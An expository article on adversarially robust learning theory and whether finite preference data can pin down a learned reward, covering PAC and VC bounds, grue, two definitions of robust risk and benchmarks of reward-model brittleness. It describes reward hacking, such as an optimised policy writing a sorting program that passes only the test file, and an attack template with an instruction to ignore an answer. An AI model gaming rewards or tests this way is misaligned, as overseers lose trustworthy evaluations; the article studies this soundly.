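# Adversarially robust learning and whether finite reward data can fix an objective

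## Background: finite samples, fitting functions and learned rewards

Adversarially robust learning is the branch of machine-learning theory concerned with predictors whose inputs an opponent chooses. In ordinary learning theory, inputs are drawn at random. The standard example is a stop sign with small alterations that make a classifier mistake it for a speed-limit sign, as Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues describe in *It Is All About Data* (2023). Theorists have proved that a predictor can need far more data to withstand chosen inputs than to handle random ones, and that in some settings no amount of data is enough.

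Those theorems matter to people who train AI systems on learned rewards. Often nobody can write down a formula for what a system should do, so developers collect judgements, such as which of two answers is better, fit a function to them, and train the system to produce whatever the function scores highly. The judgements are finite in number and the search for high scores can be very strong, so it is unclear whether the data settle what people wanted in general or only in cases like the ones they judged. One view is that finite reward data can never pin down the intended objective against a strong enough search. The theorems on robust learning seem to support this view, but whether they do depends on who picks the inputs, what counts as an error and what the learner may assume. Ordinary learning theory takes a definite position on each of these, so it comes first.

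### Many functions fit the same data

A problem with 20 possible inputs, each with a correct label of yes or no, can be labelled in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways. If the correct labels for 12 inputs are known, the other eight could each be yes or no, so 2^8 = 256 functions fit the data perfectly. One is the intended function. The other 255 are deviant extensions, which agree with the intended function on all the data but differ from it elsewhere. Eight of them are wrong on exactly one input, 70 are wrong on exactly four, and one is wrong on all eight unlabelled inputs. A thirteenth label would cut the 256 functions to 128, and it would take all 20 labels to leave only the intended function. When the inputs are photographs or paragraphs of text, there are too many to label them all.

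Nelson Goodman gave this observation its best-known philosophical form in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes a gemmologist who has examined many emeralds before some time t and found them all green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald the gemmologist has examined is therefore grue as well as green, and these observations support "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree as "all emeralds are green". The two hypotheses differ only about emeralds not examined before t, which the grue hypothesis predicts are blue and the green hypothesis predicts are green.

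It is tempting to reply that grue is a cheat, because its definition mentions a date and the definition of green does not. Goodman's answer was that this depends on the language one starts from. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with grue and bleen as basic colour words would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen", and now it is green that carries the date. The two vocabularies mirror each other exactly, so no test of grammar or meaning picks out the right one. Goodman's own solution was that people prefer predicates which they have often used for prediction before; he called such predicates entrenched. That is a description of a habit, and the habit does not come from the emeralds. (Saul Kripke later built a similar puzzle about what settles which rule a speaker has been following.)

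Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, is less troubled by the riddle. Translating from one colour vocabulary to the other adds a fixed amount to the length of a hypothesis, which matters less as learning problems grow. He therefore calls grue a "small-n effect". This seems right for large problems in the limit, but it helps less with a single data set and two particular rules, where the fixed overhead may well decide which rule is shorter.

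The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, are machine learning's version of the riddle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes/no features (hot or cold, bright or dull, reeking or not), which makes eight kinds of bowl. A learner finds out whether each of six kinds is tasty, which leaves four possible labelings of the other two. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it is entirely right under one labeling, half right under two, and entirely wrong under one, so its average error is one half. The same holds for a careful statistical method, a coin toss, and a method that always predicts the opposite of the pattern. In the 20-input problem, every method makes four mistakes on the eight unlabeled inputs, averaged over the 256 functions that fit.

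The weakness of this result is that it averages over all labelings as if they were equally likely. This assumes that the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the others, which makes learning impossible by construction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert never justified the assumption, and they keep a more modest claim that does not need it: for every learner that works from data alone, there is some task on which it does badly while another learner does well. The textbook theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) gives a quantitative version. If a learner sees n examples and there are at least 2n possible inputs, then its expected error on some task is at least one quarter, even though another learner would make no errors on that task.

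The proof spreads the probability evenly over 2n inputs, so the n examples leave at least half of them unseen. If coin tosses decide the labels, the learner is wrong on half of the unseen inputs on average, so its error averaged over all labelings is at least a quarter. At least one labeling must therefore produce an error that high.

So a learner needs an assumption that its data did not supply. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that standard methods make this explicit. Such a method takes both the data and a set of candidate functions as input, and theorems about the method are relative to that set. Choosing the set rules out many deviant extensions before any labels are available.

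### What a finite sample guarantees

The hypothesis class, H, is the set of candidate functions that a learner considers, or whose best member is the standard for judging the learner. Theorists assume that the training examples and the inputs the finished predictor must label are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, D. The risk of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels an input drawn from D.

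The standard definition of success comes from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory Leslie Valiant initiated in 1984. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, states it for realisable problems, in which some function in the class makes no errors. A learner succeeds if, for every ε and δ above zero, there is a single number of examples that guarantees, for every D and every true function in H, that the learner's output has risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the tolerated error, and δ is the allowance for an unlucky sample. The smallest such number of examples is the sample complexity.

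For a finite class the number is easy to derive, and the derivation is worth following because each assumption enters at a visible place.

1. Call a hypothesis bad if its risk is above ε. A bad hypothesis agrees with the truth on one random input with probability below 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so it agrees with the truth on all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, and this is at most e^(−εm).
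3. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses. Adding up their chances, the probability that any of them fits all m examples is below |H| · e^(−εm).
4. Set this to be no more than δ and solve for m:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With that many examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in H that fits the data has risk at most ε.

Suppose the class holds 2^20 rules, as many as 20 yes/no choices can specify, and ε and δ are both 0.01. Then ln|H| is about 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.61. Dividing their sum, 18.47, by ε gives 1,847 examples. Doubling the class adds 69 examples. Reducing δ, the chance of an unlucky sample, from one in a hundred to one in a million adds 921. Halving ε, the tolerated error, doubles the total to 3,694. If ε = 0, no finite number of examples is enough for every distribution, as Aaronson notes.

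Human judges make mistakes and disagree, so it is often too optimistic to assume that H contains an error-free hypothesis. Without that assumption, the learner can no longer reject a hypothesis at its first mistake and has to estimate each hypothesis's error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, (1/(2ε²))(ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough to estimate every error rate in the class to within ε. For the same class and tolerances, that is about 95,800 examples. Noise greatly increases the number of examples needed for a given accuracy, but the reasoning is the same.

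Counting hypotheses does not work when the class is infinite, as it is whenever a rule has a continuous parameter. In 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the labelings that a class can produce on a finite set of points. A class shatters a set of k points if it can produce all 2^k possible labelings of them. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

In the class of intervals on a line, for example, each rule labels the numbers between a and b "yes" and all other numbers "no". Given two points, an interval can cover both, only the left one, only the right one, or neither, so the class shatters them. Given three, no interval can cover the outer two and leave out the middle one. The VC dimension is therefore 2, although there are infinitely many intervals. For straight lines that divide a plane it is 3, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gives d + 1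 for linear separations in d dimensions. The class of all labelings of 20 inputs shatters the entire domain, so its VC dimension is 20, which is why 12 labels left every labeling of the other eight open.

In 1989 Blumer and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor, (d/ε) · ln(1/(δε)) examples are enough to learn a class of VC dimension d. Steve Hanneke improved this bound in 2016 with a learner that takes a majority vote among hypotheses fitted to overlapping subsamples. It needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, which matches the known lower bound up to a constant. If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size works for every distribution, so in ordinary learning a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Montasser adds that it is enough to pick any member of the class that makes the fewest errors on the data. Both facts are the baseline for robust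 learning.

All these results concern only the number of examples, but learning can also fail because it takes too much computing time. Aaronson describes classes of functions for which a modest sample determines the function well enough, but no efficient algorithm can find it if modern cryptography is sound.

### The errors that the guarantee tolerates

The finite-class bound does not rule out deviant extensions in general. Consider a hypothesis that is wrong on a region of inputs with total probability one in 10,000 and right everywhere else. A sample of 1,847 examples misses the region with probability 0.9999^1847, or about 83 per cent, so the deviant hypothesis will probably fit all the data and the learner may well choose it. This is consistent with the theorem, because the hypothesis has a risk of 0.0001, a hundred times lower than the target of 0.01. Catching this one hypothesis with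 99 per cent probability would take about 46,000 examples, and for every sample size there is a region so improbable that the sample will almost certainly miss it.

The examples rule out hypotheses that are often wrong. The remaining hypotheses can disagree with the truth only on inputs that are rare under D, and the definition of success allows for a small amount of such error. This is reasonable for many purposes. In Aaronson's example, a bank predicts which borrowers will default, and a model that misjudges one applicant in 10,000 is excellent.

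The PAC guarantee covers all the hypotheses in the class at once. When the sample is representative, every hypothesis that fits it has low risk, so the learner can choose any of them, and even an adversary could make the choice. But risk is an average over inputs, so the guarantee doesn't limit the error at any particular input. Grue is the extreme case. If D is the distribution of emeralds that people examine before t, then "all emeralds are grue" has zero risk, and by the PAC criterion it is as good a hypothesis as "all emeralds are green".

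All of these results assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Aaronson calls this assumption "the most serious drawback" of the basic model. He compares the learner to an undergraduate who crams for an exam by working through last year's problems, which works as long as this year's exam is similar.

Finite data can rule out every deviant hypothesis if the functions in the class H differ enough from one another. Suppose that any two functions in H disagree on inputs with a total probability of at least 5 per cent. Then only the true function has risk below 5 per cent, and by the same derivation 370 examples identify it exactly, with 99 per cent probability, among 2^20 candidates. Deviant extensions survive when the data are finite and the class also contains functions that differ only on rare inputs, as the class of large neural networks does. An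 argument from finite data alone is therefore incomplete, because it also needs this premise about the class.

### From comparisons to a reward, and from a reward to behaviour

Reward learning adds a second stage after fitting. Developers first fit a function, called a reward model, to human or other judgements, and then train a policy to raise the score that the function gives. A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is an answer.

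The data usually consist of comparisons. A starting policy produces two answers, a and b, to a prompt x, and a judge picks the better one. To turn such choices into numbers, developers commonly use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a reward r(x, a), and that the judge's choice is random, with odds that depend on the difference between the two rewards:

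P(judge prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

If the two rewards are equal, the judge picks each answer half the time. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the judge picks that answer about 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95 per cent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward on a given prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is one of several ambiguities that even unlimited reward data would not remove.

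Up to this point, reward learning is an ordinary prediction problem. The inputs are pairs of answers, the labels are the judge's choices, and D is the distribution of pairs that the prompts and the starting policy produce. A PAC-style theorem can guarantee that the fitted model will predict the judge's choices well on new pairs from D. Its errors will then be mostly on pairs that the starting policy rarely produces.

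Policy optimisation comes next. The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The more common method is reinforcement learning, in which a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy so as to raise its average reward. Write r̂ for the learned reward, π for the new policy and π₀ for the starting one. A typical target for the training is to make

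E[r̂(x, a)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

as large as possible, where E is the average over prompts and over the answers that π gives. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's answers have moved from the old policy's, and β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the policy close to home. With a small β the training can go a long way for a small gain in score.

To judge the outcome one needs the reward that people intended, r*. Let J(π) be the average of r* over the answers that π gives. The regret of the policy π̂ that comes out of training is the true reward lost by using it instead of the best policy available:

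Regret(π̂) = max J(π) − J(π̂)

The maximum runs over all the policies under consideration. If the best of them earns 0.9 on average and the trained one earns 0.6, the regret is 0.3, however highly r̂ rates the trained policy's answers. Nobody can compute regret in practice, since that requires r*, but a claim about whether data determine an objective has to be about regret. A reward model can be wrong on many inputs and still do no harm if the best policy under r̂ is also the best under r*.

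The reward model's risk is an average over the pairs in the training mixture, whereas regret is an average over the answers that π̂ gives. π̂ is found by searching for high values of r̂, including values that are high by mistake. The condition that Aaronson singled out, that test inputs come from the training distribution, therefore no longer holds at the optimisation stage. This is by design, because optimisation is meant to make the policy produce answers that the starting policy rarely gave.

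## The argument, and two definitions of robust error

The case against finite reward data starts from the mismatch between the answers that a reward model's guarantee covers and those that optimisation produces. It has four premises:

1. Finite reward data leave many reward functions standing.
2. Some of these survivors differ from the intended reward function on inputs that the data rarely cover.
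3. An optimiser that searches for high learned reward can reach those inputs.
4. The learned reward therefore needs a guarantee that holds on chosen inputs as well as random ones, and such guarantees cost far more data than ordinary ones, or no amount of data buys them.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weak conclusion is that reward learning sometimes fails, meaning that the optimised policy has large regret for some learners, data sizes and search budgets. One worked example is enough to prove this. The strong conclusion is that for every learner and any finite number of judgements, a strong enough search against the learned reward leads to large regret. A single learner that succeeds with a finite data set would refute it.

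The strong conclusion is false without further restriction. When the functions in a class differ enough from one another, a finite sample can identify the intended one exactly, leaving no difference for a search to exploit. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that if a learner can identify the functions in a class exactly, it can also learn the class robustly, provided robustness means agreement with the truth. A defender of the strong conclusion therefore has to restrict it to classes in which some functions differ from one another only on rare inputs, and premise 2 depends on the same restriction.

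Even with the restriction, two claims about data size are easy to confuse. The first is that for every number of examples, there is some problem on which the learner fails. The second is that there is a single problem on which the learner fails no matter how many examples it gets. Every sample size leaves some errors too rare to catch, but that supports only the first claim. A developer faces one problem, with one intended reward, so even if the first claim is true, collecting more data may fix the failure.

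Gourdeau and colleagues also describe a problem where more data never helps. Of two candidate rules for labelling strings of bits, one copies the first bit and the other copies the second. The first two bits are always equal in the distribution that supplies the examples, so both rules fit every sample and have an ordinary risk of zero. But an adversary who may flip a single bit can make the rules disagree on any input, and the learner can then only guess which is right. The same would happen if, in every pair of answers that judges compared, the more accurate answer was also the longer one. A reward for accuracy and a reward for length would fit the judges' choices equally well at any sample size.

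The learner fails in this example because its data include no strings whose first two bits differ. One such labelled string would show which rule is right, but even a billion more of the usual strings would not. So for a fixed problem, the strong conclusion holds only if the data never cover some inputs, or cover them too rarely for anyone to collect enough, and an optimiser reaches those inputs. Whether real optimisers reach them is an empirical question.

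### Two ways to count an error

Premise 4 requires a guarantee on chosen inputs, and theorists define error on such inputs in two ways. Let c be the true function, h the learned one and D the distribution of inputs. The perturbation set U(x) contains the inputs that an adversary may change x into. For bit strings, U(x) is usually the set of all strings that differ from x in at most some fixed number of places.

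Corrupted-input risk: R_C(h, c) = Pr over x from D [ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x) ]

Error-region risk: R_E(h, c) = Pr over x from D [ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z) ]

Corrupted-input risk compares the prediction at the altered input with the original input's label, while error-region risk compares it with the altered input's label. The names come from *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019). Other writers call these constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball risk, respectively.

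Suppose a clinic counts 38.0 °C or more as a fever, every patient has a temperature of 37.8, and an adversary may shift the number by up to 0.5. A learned rule reports a fever only from 38.5 upwards. It outputs "no fever" for every value from 37.3 to 38.3, which matches each patient's original label, so its corrupted-input risk is 0. But the true label at 38.1 is "fever", so the rule is wrong there and its error-region risk is 1. The clinic's own rule has a corrupted-input risk of 1 and an error-region risk of 0. The learned rule's "no fever" is right if the shift comes from a faulty thermometer, because the patients are still well, but wrong if they really have warmed to 38.0 or above.

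If the truth is constant within each perturbation set, then c(z) = c(x) for every z the adversary can reach, so the two conditions are the same and the risks are equal for every h. Diochnos and colleagues think this holds for images and speech, where small enough changes do not usually alter the label a person would give. It does not hold for all images, because a few strokes can turn a handwritten three into an eight, as Gourdeau (2023) points out in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*. When the truth can change within a perturbation set, neither risk bounds the other, as the clinic example shows.

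### When the true function fails its own test

Parity functions are the extreme case. A parity function adds up the bits at certain positions and outputs 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. If the positions are the first three, the string 10110 gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the output is 0. Flipping the second bit makes the sum 3 and the output 1. Flipping any one of the three bits reverses the output. An adversary who can flip one bit can therefore turn any input into a string whose parity differs from the original label, so the true function has a corrupted-input risk of 1 against itself. Gourdeau and colleagues observe that this holds under every distribution.

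A function that always outputs 0 does better. Under the uniform distribution it is wrong on half the strings, and no flip can change its output, so its corrupted-input risk is 1/2. No function has a lower risk, because an input and its flipped neighbour have opposite labels and each lies in the other's perturbation set. A function can therefore be correct under every allowed perturbation for at most one of them.

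More ordinary functions behave similarly. One example is the rule "yes if the first three bits are all 1", again with uniformly distributed inputs and an adversary who can flip one bit. The adversary can change the answer when all three bits are 1 or exactly one of them is 0. This covers four of the eight patterns, so the rule has a corrupted-input risk of 1/2 against itself. A rule that always outputs no has a risk of only 1/8 against the same target.

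The two definitions give "realisable" different meanings. Under error-region risk, the true function always has zero risk, so a problem is realisable whenever the class contains that function. Under corrupted-input risk, some function in the class must also give one correct answer throughout each perturbation set, which rules out parity. Theorems about corrupted-input risk either assume such a function exists or use a weaker standard of success. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) covers both cases. When no such function exists, the learner need only come within ε of the best robust risk in the class.

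That standard can become very easy to meet. If the adversary has no limits, U(x) is the whole input space. Any h that outputs both labels then has a corrupted-input risk of 1, because the adversary can always find an input where h's output differs from the true label of x. The learner therefore has to compete only with the two constant functions, and its whole task is to find out which label is more common. By the Hoeffding bound, 300 examples are enough to estimate both constants' error rates to within 0.1 with 99 per cent probability, however complicated the true function is.

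Under error-region risk, the same adversary makes the task as hard as it can be. If h differs from the truth on even one input, the adversary moves every input to that one, and the risk is 1. A hypothesis that errs on one input in 10,000 therefore has the same risk as one that is wrong everywhere. The learner has to match the truth exactly, so if the class allows every labelling, it has to see the label of every input.

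So premise 4 means something different under each definition. Diochnos and colleagues prove that some problems need exponentially many examples under error-region risk, whereas earlier results under corrupted-input risk required only polynomially more examples. But Montasser and colleagues show that, under corrupted-input risk, there are classes that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it has. Anyone who cites such a theorem against reward learning first has to say which kind of error a reward model makes.

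### The same terms in reward learning

The table gives two translations. In one, an optimiser replaces the starting policy's answer with a new one. In the other, the answer keeps its meaning and only its wording or format changes.

| Term | Robust classification | Optimising a policy against a reward model | Rewording a fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | An image or a string of bits | A prompt with an answer from the starting policy | A prompt with an answer |
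| Label | The true class | The true reward r* of whichever answer is under judgement | The verdict on the original wording |
| Perturbation set | Inputs within a fixed distance | Answers within the search budget | Versions with the same meaning |
| Adversary | An attacker | Best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning | Ordinary variation, or a search for wordings that score well |
| Error | The wrong class at the chosen input | The learned reward r̂ misjudges the new answer | r̂ changes its verdict although the merits are the same |
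| Matching risk | Depends on the problem | Error-region | Corrupted-input |

The definition of an error needs some adjustment, because rewards are numbers. A learned reward will almost never equal the true one exactly, and adding a constant to every answer's reward on a prompt makes no difference to anyone's choices. A version that avoids both difficulties counts wrong orderings. For a prompt x and a starting answer a, it is

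Pr [ some a′ in U(x, a) has r̂(x, a′) > r̂(x, a) and r*(x, a′) < r*(x, a) ]

This is the probability that the optimiser can reach an answer that r̂ scores higher than the starting answer but that is actually worse. It doesn't count answers that r̂ undervalues, since optimising r̂ does not favour them. Undervaluing can still cause regret if it makes the optimiser miss the best answer.

For optimised policies, error-region risk is usually the right counterpart, because a new answer has its own true value, which doesn't depend on the old answer. Suppose the prompt asks for a program that sorts a list. The starting policy writes one that works. The optimiser finds another that returns correct output only for the lists in the test file, and r̂ scores it higher. The error is that r̂ rates the new program above its true value. Corrupted-input risk would count a reward model as stable if it gave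 both programs the same high score, even though the new program's score would be wrong. It would also penalise a reward model for correctly giving a higher score to a faster program that sorts every list.

Even the intended reward r* would do badly under corrupted-input risk, much as a parity function does, because training is supposed to move the policy to answers of different value. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer error-region risk for a related reason. They want an adversary to gain only from inputs where the learned function and the truth disagree.

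Error-region risk is harder to measure, however, because somebody has to judge a new answer to find out whether r̂ is wrong about it. Corrupted-input risk at an example depends only on h and the label already in the data, so a developer can look for failures without collecting new labels.

The translation is also weak in its treatment of the adversary. Error-region risk counts any mistake within reach, however hard it is to find, but an optimiser may miss most of them. A large error-region risk therefore means that search could lead to regret, but it implies actual regret only if premise 3 holds.

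### Rewording that should leave a score unchanged

Corrupted-input risk does fit changes that should make no difference, such as typos, synonyms or a new layout. For these changes, one judgement labels a whole perturbation set. Suppose the 20 inputs of the earlier problem fall into five groups of four, and everyone agrees that inputs in the same group deserve the same label. That agreement alone cuts the number of possible functions from 1,048,576 to 32, and one label from each group then identifies the correct function. Premise 1 is much weaker for such changes, provided that the reward model gives all inputs in a group the same label.

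Reward models often fail to rank answers consistently when the texts are altered in ways that shouldn't change the order. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) started from RewardBench, a standard test set in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. They measured how often a reward model scores the better answer higher, before and after altering the texts in 28 ways. Some alterations are fixed templates, such as ten quotation marks on either side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases and repeated translation into Spanish and back. The rest apply to code, mathematics or safety prompts. They tested ten models from the top of the RewardBench ranking in December 2024. They mostly compared rankings rather than raw scores, because quotation marks might make an answer slightly worse, but adding them to both answers shouldn't change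 which one is better.

Accuracy fell across the models and the kinds of change, in many cases to below chance. Of the seven models that output a numerical score, the one most accurate on the original texts was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 alterations. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, while the wrong solution always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats without changing the mathematics, accuracy could fall from above 95 per cent to 73 per cent. "Prefer the boxed answer" is a deviant extension of "prefer the correct answer", since the two agree on every original pair. A model that relied only on the box would have fallen from 100 per cent to zero, so a model at 73 per cent seems to rely mostly on correctness and partly on format.

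These figures probably understate the errors a search could find. Corrupted-input risk counts an error if any permitted change causes one, but Wu and colleagues designed their changes without reference to a particular model, and they expect targeted changes to do more damage. However, not all 28 changes clearly leave the input equivalent. A language model wrote the paraphrases, with only small-scale checks on their meaning, and one template copies the better answer into the prompt along with an instruction to ignore it.

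*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It paraphrased the answers in its own benchmark and reports that the preferences of reward models survived. This is compatible with the results from reWordBench if a plain paraphrase is one of the milder changes. In a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way, paraphrase lowered accuracy on ordinary chat by 5.0 percentage points, while the other changes lowered it by 15.9. On safety prompts, however, paraphrase lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, more than the other changes did.

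Averages can hide the failures that matter most under search. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether each of ten kinds of change to the input lowers a reward model's average confidence in the better answer. The method is good at distinguishing a systematic weakness from sampling noise, but a model could pass even if a few wordings made it score the worse answer higher.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, came closer to the definition of corrupted-input risk, because they looked for a contradiction anywhere in a set of equivalent wordings. They studied models that take a recording of a robot and score its progress on an instructed task from 1 to 5. They kept each recording fixed and reworded the instruction, discarding every paraphrase that any of three language models judged to differ in meaning. This left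 2,390 recordings and 21,673 paraphrases. A recording counted as contradictory if a model scored it 1 or 2 under one wording and 4 or 5 under another.

The hardest rewordings turned a description of an action into a description of the goal, or the reverse. Given these, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory scores for 60.7 per cent of recordings, GPT-5.1 for 30.0 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 16.4 per cent. RoboReward-4B, a much smaller model trained specifically to score robots, did so for 8.6 per cent. At least one of two contradictory scores must be wrong, so each share is a lower bound on that model's corrupted-input risk over the wordings tried.

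A stable model can still be inaccurate. A model that gave every recording a 3 would be perfectly consistent, just as no adversary can change the output of a constant function. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable of the general-purpose models, but its average score was about one point away from the human average, as was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's.

When Jeung and colleagues used the two models' scores to pick the best of 20 recordings, the results differed a great deal. Regret, measured in points of true progress, was 1.33 for Flash-Lite, hardly better than the 1.40 of a random pick, and 0.58 for Sonnet. Across 11 models, the correlation between contradiction and regret was 0.88. That does not show that the contradictions caused the regret, since a better model may do well on both. There are also exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout, which contradicted itself more often than Llama 4 Maverick but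 had slightly lower regret.

People know in advance which wordings are equivalent, so they can build that knowledge into training. Wu and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the squared difference between a reward model's scores for an answer and for its paraphrase. On ordinary chat, the average loss of accuracy fell from 15.3 points to 7.9, and the penalty also helped with kinds of changes not used in training. However, accuracy on the unaltered chat texts fell from 93.6 to 90.5 per cent. When they used the reward models to select a policy's answers or to train the policy, a language model acting as judge preferred the results from the penalised model in up to 59 per cent of cases. Jeung and colleagues used a similar penalty on a small general-purpose model and cut its contradictions under the hardest rewordings from 20.0 to 5.7 per cent. Part of that gain presumably comes simply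 from training on labelled recordings, since RoboReward-4B had already reached 8.6 per cent.

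## Two overlapping classes: robustness that costs more data

Premise 4 is that a guarantee on chosen inputs requires far more data than an ordinary one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a problem simple enough to work through by hand. Each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Inputs of class +1 scatter around a centre θ and inputs of class −1 around −θ, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner knows everything about the problem except θ.

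The coordinates of θ are about 1 in size, so θ has length √d. The noise can be much larger, up to a constant times d^(1/4), and then the two classes overlap almost completely in any single coordinate. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to ε. Robust error here means corrupted-input risk. The main results are these, with c, C and c′ as constants:

- **Theorem 4.** If σ ≤ c · d^(1/4), one labelled example is enough, with high probability, for an ordinary error of at most 1 per cent.
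- **Theorem 5.** With noise in the same range, averaging n examples gives a robust error of at most 1 per cent, with high probability, once n ≥ C · ε²√d. This holds for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. For smaller ε, one example is enough.
- **Theorem 6.** Draw each coordinate of θ from a standard normal distribution and set σ = c · d^(1/4). If n ≤ c′ · ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d).

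An error of one half is no better than that of a rule that always answers +1, which is right about one class and wrong about the other whatever the adversary does. For a fixed ε, a learner therefore needs one example for ordinary accuracy but on the order of √d examples for robust accuracy, up to a logarithmic factor. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends this gap to a broader family of Gaussian models.

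### One example against ten

The constants in these theorems are conservative, so calculating a case directly is more informative. Let d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, and let every coordinate of θ be +1 or −1. The learner multiplies each example by its label and averages the results to get the weights w. It classifies a new input x by the sign of the sum of w_i · x_i over all coordinates.

With one example, each weight is +1 or −1 plus noise of size 5, and about 42 per cent of the weights have the wrong sign. The rule is still very accurate. It answers correctly when its score, the total multiplied by the true label, is positive. The score averages about 10,000, since each coordinate contributes about 1. Noise in the new input gives the score a standard deviation of σ times the length of w, which is 5 × √(10,000 × 26), or about 2,550. The rule makes an error only when this noise lowers the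 score by at least 3.9 standard deviations, which happens for about one input in 20,000.

The adversary's best move is to shift every coordinate by 0.5 against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the L1 norm of w, the sum of the absolute weights. The average absolute weight is about 4.07, so the L1 norm is about 40,700 and the score falls by about 0.5 × 40,700, or 20,300. The typical score drops from 10,000 to about −10,300, and the rule is wrong on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs.

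| Examples averaged | Average score before the attack | Standard deviation | Loss to the adversary | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 20,300 | about 1 in 20,000 | above 99.9% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 1,220 | 9,800 | negligible | about 43% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 940 | 7,530 | negligible | about 0.4% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 750 | 6,130 | negligible | below 1 in a million |

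Noise in the weights does little harm on random inputs because it is independent of the noise in the input, so their products mostly cancel. An adversary, however, can reduce the margin by ε times the size of each weight, whether that weight reflects θ or only noise, and these reductions add up. Averaging more examples shrinks the noisy part of the weights and so limits how much the adversary can reduce the margin.

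A learner given θ would lose only 5,000 points of score and keep a margin of ten standard deviations. So a robust rule exists, and the only difficulty is finding it from few examples. The adversary's changes to an input also almost never change the true rule's answer, so corrupted-input risk and error-region risk are nearly equal here, and the result applies whichever definition fits reward models.

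### Why no learner escapes

Theorem 6 shows, with a short proof, that no learning rule can do better than the one in the table when d is large enough.

1. Multiply every example by its label. The results all scatter around θ, and their average z̄ contains everything that the sample reveals about θ.
2. By Bayes' rule, θ given the sample is Gaussian around μ = (n/(σ² + n)) · z̄. As far as anyone can tell from the sample, a new input of class +1 is therefore Gaussian around μ and a new input of class −1 is Gaussian around −μ, with equal variance.
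3. Suppose no coordinate of μ is larger than ε in size. The adversary can then subtract μ from every input of class +1 and add μ to every input of class −1. Both classes now have the same distribution, centred on zero.
4. The learner's rule, whatever it is, answers −1 on some region of the space. Let p be the probability of that region under the shared distribution. The rule is wrong on a fraction p of class +1 and a fraction 1 − p of class −1, so its average error under this attack is exactly one half.
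5. It remains to check how often the supposition in step 3 is true. Over random draws of θ and the sample, each coordinate of μ is Gaussian with standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)). The largest of d such coordinates stays below 2√(2 ln d) standard deviations with probability at least 1 − 1/d. If n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 ln d), this keeps every coordinate of μ within ε. Putting σ = c · d^(1/4) into the condition gives Theorem 6.

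Step 4 holds however the learner arrived at its rule, so a large neural network with unlimited computing time does no better than simple averaging. More examples do help, because they bring μ closer to θ, and most of θ's coordinates are too large for the adversary to cancel.

For the worked example, the condition in step 5 comes to n ≤ 0.08, so the theorem does not exclude a better rule that needs only one example. At d = 1,000,000, with σ raised in proportion, to 15.8, the theorem rules out an expected robust error below about 49 per cent for any learner with two examples, even though one example still gives an ordinary error of about one in 30,000. After one example, a typical coordinate of μ is only about 0.06 in size, and the adversary can change the same coordinate of an input by much more than that. Over a million coordinates, these small values add up to a vector of length 63, four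 times σ. The evidence about the class is spread thinly over many coordinates, and the adversary may alter all of them.

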